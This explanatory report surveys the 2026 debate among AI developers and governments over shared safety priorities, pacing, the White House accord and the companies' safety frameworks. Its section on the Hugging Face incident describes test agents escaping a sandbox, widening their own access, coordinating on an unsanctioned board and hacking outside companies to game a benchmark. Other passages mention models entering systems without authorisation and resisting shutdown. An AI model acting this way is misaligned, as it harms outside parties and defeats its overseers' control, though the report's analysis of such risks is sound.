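# Can everyone who controls frontier AI be expected to agree on safety priorities?

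## Who controls frontier AI, and what would agreement mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these systems write software, help with research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Few organisations can build them, because training takes enormous computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has projected that a single future training run could need $100 billion in capital, according to Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute. A handful of companies therefore decide how the technology develops, and a handful of governments can fund, restrict or forbid their work. An actor here is any company or government with the power to decide on the training, release or use of frontier AI.

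Many plans for keeping AI safe assume that these actors, despite their rivalry, will settle on common practices, meaning safety measures that several of them carry out in similar form, whatever their reasons. Whether they will depends partly on their safety priorities, which are the dangers each puts first and how much speed, money or advantage it would give up to reduce them.

Two dangers come up constantly. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts how both became less hypothetical in 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely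 used software for nearly two decades, an ability that would be useful to criminals. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A more drastic measure is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

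### The companies

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which Gul lists under its earlier name, xAI, also train large models. Microsoft builds models too, but much of its power comes from running data centres that other developers rent, as Amazon and Google also do.

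Each developer decides when to train a larger model, how long to test it and who gets to run it. The last choice can be impossible to undo. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It gives up these controls if it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) describes a model of each kind. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block requests. The Beijing company Moonshot AI has published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it cannot restrict how people use the model or stop them from removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

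China is a major force in open-weight AI, and its field is far more crowded than the American one. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are among the strongest developers, and Gul adds ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and several more, each with its own family of models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined only in June 2026, and by the end of that month its LongCat 2.0 had reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity on a marketplace reflects price as well as quality, so this ranking does not show that Meituan is at the frontier. But an agreement that every serious Chinese developer had signed in the spring would have been incomplete by the summer.

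All of these companies need chips. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the design of AI processors, develops some models of its own, but it has more power over other developers, because it influences who can train a large model. It decides which chips to build and which customers to supply first, within US export limits. Some developers have far more computing power than others. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A refusal by Nvidia no longer keeps a developer out, since Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, but it does make the work harder. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, notes in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Chinese chips often use different software systems, and that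 developers lose time adapting their models to each.

### The governments

The US government has the most direct power over frontier AI, since the leading companies fall under its jurisdiction. It can legislate, and it controls exports of advanced chips. Chatham House judges that it prefers to shield the industry from regulation, although Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos pushed the Trump administration into what Axios calls an unprecedented role as gatekeeper.

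It is harder to say how tightly Beijing controls its own developers. Chatham House describes China's AI laboratories as "state-directed", which fits poorly with Gul's description of many companies competing with one another as hard as they compete with foreign ones. The state probably sets a direction and lets the companies compete within it. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that direction was to use AI in manufacturing, health care and government services. He said policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

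The EU has few frontier developers of its own, but it can set conditions for anyone who wants to sell there. Its AI Act is binding. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties on transparency, safety and security. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the code, but Chatham House considers it vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

Britain has no comparable statute. Its influence comes mainly from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. When the government announced the institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. Chatham House estimates that the major laboratories spend more than that in a single week. Regulators elsewhere also lack the computing power and staff to check most of a developer's claims, so they rely heavily on what developers choose to report or let them test.

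### How far behind are the Chinese models?

How much Chinese consent to any safety measure matters depends a lot on how close Chinese developers are to the frontier. The best current estimate is that they lag by roughly four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reached that range by matching GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, with older closed models that performed about as well on hacking tasks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In December AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held". AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

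Those results concern hacking only. On general ability, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated after tests in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, shows a similar gap over a longer period. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average.

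By other measures, the gap looks almost closed. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October, China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance of the two countries' top models differed by only about 3 per cent.

A difference of 3 per cent and a lag of six months can both be accurate, because a lagging model scores almost as well as the leader on a test that every strong model nearly completes. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on one set of school mathematics problems, against 98.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in a different programming language, it scored 41.7 against 78.0. Developers also cannot tune a model to an unpublished test. Z.ai placed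 GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI made itself.

Kimi K3 went through a similar correction. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at hacking than the newest frontier models. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that the same delay covers more progress than it used to.

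These figures all exclude models that developers have not released, so the true gap between open and closed models could be larger. Once a closed model can do something dangerous, AISI uses the gap to forecast when the same capability will be available to anyone, without the safeguards the first developer could apply.

### Four kinds of agreement

People who expect the actors to agree, and people who are sure they never will, are often talking about different things.

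| Agreement on | The question | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How likely is a given harm, and how bad would it be? | Similar estimates from the same evidence |
| Values | How much risk is acceptable, and for whose benefit? | The same line between tolerable and intolerable |
| Practices | What should an actor do? | The same tests, safeguards or limits on release |
| Commitments | What must an actor do, even when it would rather not? | The same duties, with a cost for breaking them |

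Suppose two developers both estimate a one in fifty chance that publishing a certain model's weights will lead to a serious cyberattack within a year. They agree on the facts, but one thinks the risk is worth taking to let hospitals and universities run the model on their own machines, while the other does not and keeps the weights private. More evidence about cyberattacks would not resolve this, because they disagree about values. If the first developer changed its mind and kept its weights private too, the two would share a practice but no commitment, so either could still publish next year.

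People can broadly agree on what should happen without committing to do it. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", as Axios reported. But the petition did not bind any company to slow down, and its signatories said competitive pressure was too intense for any laboratory to do so alone.

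### The strong and weak forms of the assumption

The strong form of the assumption is that all the actors will come to agree on safety priorities and act on them. The weak form is that enough of them will agree on enough practices to contain the main dangers. How many is enough depends on the danger. A single developer can make a hacking tool available to everyone by publishing a model's weights, whereas good security at one company protects that company's models whatever its rivals do.

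Proposals for worldwide pacing need something close to the strong form. The petition urges Washington to back an international framework capable of slowing AI development, and in June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause it. Both would need nearly every actor capable of frontier work to take part, though neither is a prediction that the world will agree unprompted. An actor that stayed out could soon take the lead, since it would start only a few months behind. American laboratories and policymakers who oppose a unilateral slowdown make much the same point about China.

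More modest proposals depend on the weak form. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) want the United States to pursue safety both on its own and in cooperation with others. Chinese agreement would help their programme, but the programme could start without it. They worry about a race to the bottom, in which competitors each cut safety because they fear that others will, though they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Others hope for a race to the top, in which competitors each raise safety because staff, customers or the public reward it. The EU's Code of Practice also depends on the weak form, because it can do some good if most large developers follow it, even if a few refuse.

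Chatham House rejects both forms, at least under present conditions. It argues that the US has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would open its model weights and training processes to outsiders. More fundamentally, it argues that governments no longer share sources of information that would let them agree on the facts, and that their values are diverging. A durable system of governance might emerge only in response to a crisis.

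Chatham House's argument is more persuasive about binding treaties than about common practices. It notes that most major AI companies signed the EU's code, and they did so under the conditions it describes. It also holds that international agreements cannot proceed without "shared basic assessments of risk", so actors would have to agree on facts before they could agree on commitments. The weak form of agreement does not require this if actors adopt the same safeguard for different reasons. For example, one might want to prevent theft of its model, and another to prevent its model from escaping.

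## What do the US developers say they agree on?

Employees of rival American developers reached a public agreement before most of their chief executives did. More than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces their successors. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that, according to the signatories, the leading companies believe they are close to this, and capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

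Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be used only if a slowdown became necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify what the tools would be. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed while admitting that he did not know what form they should take.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories made on the day of publication, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. The total had grown to 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Nearly half the early signatures came from one company, so the list is weaker evidence of agreement between companies than its length suggests. Very senior people at several companies signed, including Anthropic's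 chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but they could not speak for their employers. Meta's chief AI scientist signed in July, and by mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had come out against a coordinated slowdown.

Seventy people on the copied list left comments, and they agree on the request but on little else. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thinks the current pace is not yet dangerous. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls trying to build things smarter than humans without international governance "insane and suicidal". David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a planned attempt than one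 improvised in a crisis.

They also disagree about who should be in charge and whether to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, worries that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wants a larger share of research and development devoted to safety, without reducing the total.

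People who disagree about whether to slow down can all support having the ability to do so, which helps explain why so many of them signed the petition. The petition is good evidence that many people inside the companies take the danger seriously, but it does little to show that they would agree on when to act.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, a week before the petition appeared. It affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another company, Modal Labs. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced refusals, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents find and exploit flaws in real software. According to The Decoder, the agents used a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, gave themselves wider access rights and reached a machine connected to the internet. They then concluded that Hugging Face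 might hold the benchmark's solutions.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR thought the agents were trying more to learn how the evaluation was scored than to steal the answers.

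The incident changed the mind of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had until then been a leading advocate of faster development. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reports. He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and soon afterwards he said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself against the new capabilities. By the end of September, Anthropic had also reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

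### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the petition he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down now. His first reason was that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei conceded that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents, equally out of line with its developers' intentions, could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

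Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

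His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They would check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its rivals.
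2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some forms of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

For the third step, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Agreeing to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

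### The replies

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after publication. Altman agreed at lunchtime that developers need to pace frontier development. In the evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

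Days earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had published a post supporting mandatory national safety requirements. According to the summary in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Lehane wanted common tests, independent assessment, clear rules for reporting incidents and shared ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. He said OpenAI would work with other laboratories with or without government support, and would argue for international ways to decide when development should slow or stop. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too, and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

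Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the idea of coordination. Zuckerberg argued that each laboratory already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models at a safe pace, and faces "significant liability" if those models cause harm. Huang said each company should pace itself until it is confident the market would appreciate its product, and that "we don't need any new laws".

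Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he did not want a handful of companies to run the effort. He wanted countries, other industries and universities to have a say. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, shared the goal of developing advanced AI safely, and then criticised Anthropic for the way it treats its models.

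| Issue | Who supports it | Who has reservations or objects |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinated slowdown | Amodei, Altman and Musk; Hassabis, with details to settle | Zuckerberg and Huang want each company to set its own pace; Nadella does not want a few companies in control |
| Outside evaluators | Amodei and Altman have promised to admit them; Nadella likes the idea | Musk has proposed that competitors review each other's models |
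| New law | Amodei and Altman | Huang opposes it; Zuckerberg points to existing liability; Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge a release |
| A common standards body | Hassabis has proposed one; Amodei suggests a global body as one option for testing | Nadella wants any shared effort to represent more than the leading companies |

The body Hassabis proposed would design and run tests in areas that matter to national security. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. He wrote that the industry would probably have to fund it so that it could attract good technical staff and pay for the computing power that large tests need. Industry funding would remedy the shortage of money and expertise that holds back public regulators, but it would also make the examiners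 depend on the companies they examine.

In an interview that summer, Musk suggested instead that competitors examine each new model for a week or two before release, since they have the expertise and "an incentive to keep the others honest". But competitors also have an incentive to delay a strong product, so somebody neutral would still have to decide which objections counted.

Even the supporters of pacing may not mean the same thing by it. Altman has described progress that stays rapid but is slower than it could be, because safety checks and monitoring take time and money. By that definition, a company paces itself just by doing its safety work properly, and Zuckerberg could say that Meta already does. Amodei's second step would go further by limiting the rate of progress even for a company that thought its own work was safe, though none of the supporters has named a rate.

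The real dispute with Zuckerberg and Huang is over whether a company acting alone has enough reason to be careful. Liability and the fear of losing customers discourage releases that would embarrass the developer, but they are less effective against the catastrophe Amodei describes. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars could exceed what a company is able to pay, and most of it would fall on people who were never its customers. A company would also gain less by holding back if it expected its rivals to continue. Zuckerberg's argument therefore holds better for ordinary product failures than for the dangers that started the debate.

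### The White House accord

On 29 September, all of these companies except Microsoft signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he posted the text and a page of signatures on Truth Social, his social network. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for SpaceXAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company.

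The companies promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
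4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in legislation, and they commit to the steps in any case.

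Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also contained little that was new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that the leading laboratories' guardrails do not always work. For example, OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate its model from the internet before the Hugging Face incident, but the model bypassed it.

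None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models or sets a level of danger at which it must stop. The third layer comes closest to Amodei's embedded evaluators but gives outsiders a narrower job. An auditor who checks only whether controls are "operating as intended" can approve a weak control that works as designed. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

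Enforcement is also missing. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Much therefore depends on whether executives and directors listen to their own staff. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems.

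These gaps explain how Zuckerberg and Huang could sign without changing their minds. Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is nearly what Zuckerberg had written two weeks before. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that at the White House Zuckerberg talked about the companies' agreement on audits and controls, and about winning the public's trust. Huang had opposed new laws, and the accord created none. Nvidia also gave up less than the others, because its main business is selling chips and the layers apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models.

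Amodei signed the same text and told reporters that it was only "a start". He could regard it as a foundation for outside inspection and law, while Huang could regard it as making both unnecessary. The six companies had not agreed on a set of practices in the exchange over the essay. They did so in this document because it left out the question that divided them, which was whether inspection and law were needed.

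### Does talk of safety serve the leading companies?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, responded to Amodei's essay that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. The suspicion here is that the leading companies want rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot.

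The developers have reasons to want to choose their own rules. Berkowitz observes that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Members of Congress were pressing for action before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal, a much harsher measure than embedded evaluators.

Safety and self-interest can also favor the same policy. Willison recounts that in July Anthropic published its own position on open-weight models instead of signing an industry letter about them. Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated banning such models, but he warned that they could be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A crackdown might keep dangerous capabilities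 from spreading, and it would certainly make it harder for competitors to copy Anthropic's work cheaply.

Amodei acknowledges the accusation and replies that Anthropic has spent years studying the risks and supporting regulation in spite of it. A long record doesn't rule out self-interest, but sacrifices are better evidence against it, and the developers have made some. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit evaluators, though no law required it. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. However, OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion or more from private investors at the time, which makes the delay look like less of a sacrifice.

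The charge also fits some proposals better than others. Licences and compulsory audits carry fixed costs, which burden small companies more than large ones. A limit on the speed of frontier development would instead hold back the leaders while everyone behind them caught up. Amodei and Altman would have little reason to ask for one if they wanted only to protect their position, unless they expected it never to happen. A self-interested warning can also be true. Altman may have gained from talking about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but they did break in.

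Sacks soon stopped holding the companies to his own test. When they signed the White House accord, he praised them for "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, although the accord did not require any of them to slow down.

### Is it safe to care about a model's welfare?

Suleyman's disagreement with Anthropic is separate from the debate about speed. In his reply to Amodei, he objected to people treating AI models as if they were human and named Claude as an example. He argued that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity would already be hard, and that treating it like a person adds to the risk.

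Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. In October it nevertheless announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Suleyman, who argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, later called the protection of model welfare "very dangerous". He argues that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026).

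Researchers could test part of this by training two otherwise similar models, teaching only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how each responds to attempts to shut it down or retrain it. If the model taught that its welfare matters resisted more, Suleyman would have a strong argument against that kind of training, but not against a rule that only stops users from being cruel.

The test would not show whether a model can suffer, or how much control people should give up to avoid a small chance of harming it. Someone who takes that chance seriously might accept a slightly less obedient model, but Suleyman would not. Anthropic and Microsoft both say they want to keep AI under human control, but Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, thinks a precaution that Anthropic considers reasonable is hazardous.

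## Do the developers' practices match?

The White House accord left each company to decide when a capability becomes dangerous and what to do about it. The companies had already begun to answer those questions in their safety frameworks, which show their priorities in more detail than a reply to an essay can. METR proposed such frameworks, and developers began publishing them in September 2023. Twelve developers, none of them Chinese, had published one when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared them. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

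All of them match capabilities to safeguards, but Anthropic and OpenAI do so quite differently.

### Which dangers count, and from what point

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models that could sabotage the organisation using them, and one concerns the automation of research. OpenAI sets out its rules in two documents. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules, and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained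 the foundation of its approach.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons | The model helps novices create known threats |
| Biological and chemical weapons, upper threshold | A well-funded team can do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can produce a threat without human help |
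| Cyberattacks | No threshold | At the top level, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own |
| Loss of control | A model that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets, could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe likelier | Three levels, based on autonomy and the ability to evade monitoring; mostly exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Models can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles | At the top level, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
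| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |

OpenAI and Anthropic are closest on biological weapons. Both set their lower threshold at a model that could turn a beginner into a threat, and both measure the danger against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one using the tools of 2021. For its upper threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If they instead compared each new model with those already on the market, each release would raise the baseline for the next, and every developer could say that its model added very little danger.

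The developers are further apart on automated research. Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress to double, and progress compounds. In its example, if models would normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold improvement. AI doing the research must also plausibly be the cause, not just more staff or chips. OpenAI's top level requires progress to be about five times as fast as in 2024. The companies agree that self-improving AI is dangerous, but one could declare an emergency well before the other.

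A developer may guard against a risk that its safety framework doesn't cover. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking, yet the company restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic says it keeps the framework focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with other concerns elsewhere. Someone who compared only the frameworks would wrongly conclude that OpenAI takes cyberattacks far more seriously than Anthropic does.

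Conversely, a developer's documents can change more than its priorities, as may have happened at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI made its previously mandatory tests for disinformation voluntary in April 2025. A year later, OpenAI included manipulation again in its Governance Framework, whose four categories are the ones that the EU's Code of Practice requires. But OpenAI still calls its work on manipulation exploratory, and thinks that monitoring a model after release is more useful for this risk than testing it beforehand.

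Other American developers have drawn the boundaries differently. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and models that undermine human control. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI (now SpaceXAI) set numerical limits in August 2025. One condition for releasing a model was that it lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. That limit was very lenient, though it was easier to check than a phrase like "significantly help".

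### What a threshold triggers

If a model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons, the company must keep its classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) at least as robust as the first generation, keep looking for ways around them, and protect its model weights against theft. At the upper threshold, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats.

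Anthropic recommends more for the whole industry than it promises to do itself. It thinks a developer whose models can automate research should have security that would stop most attacks by the best state-backed hackers, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Once its own models can do this, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

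OpenAI has two main levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the change of pace that month: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, according to its *Path to Astra*.

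OpenAI gave up money and speed for safety in its response to the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and put its largest training run on hold. It also began to monitor every token (a small unit of text that a model processes) in all reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed.

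But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Every framework of this kind has this weakness, because its safeguards start only after someone, usually the developer, recognises the danger.

The final decision also stays inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board. Outsiders must review the assessment only if the trust requests it, or if the assessment covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. According to Constantin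 (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, applied regardless of what other developers did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this had not happened yet. One executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

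Three conditional promises replaced it. The first two apply to models past the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
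- If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

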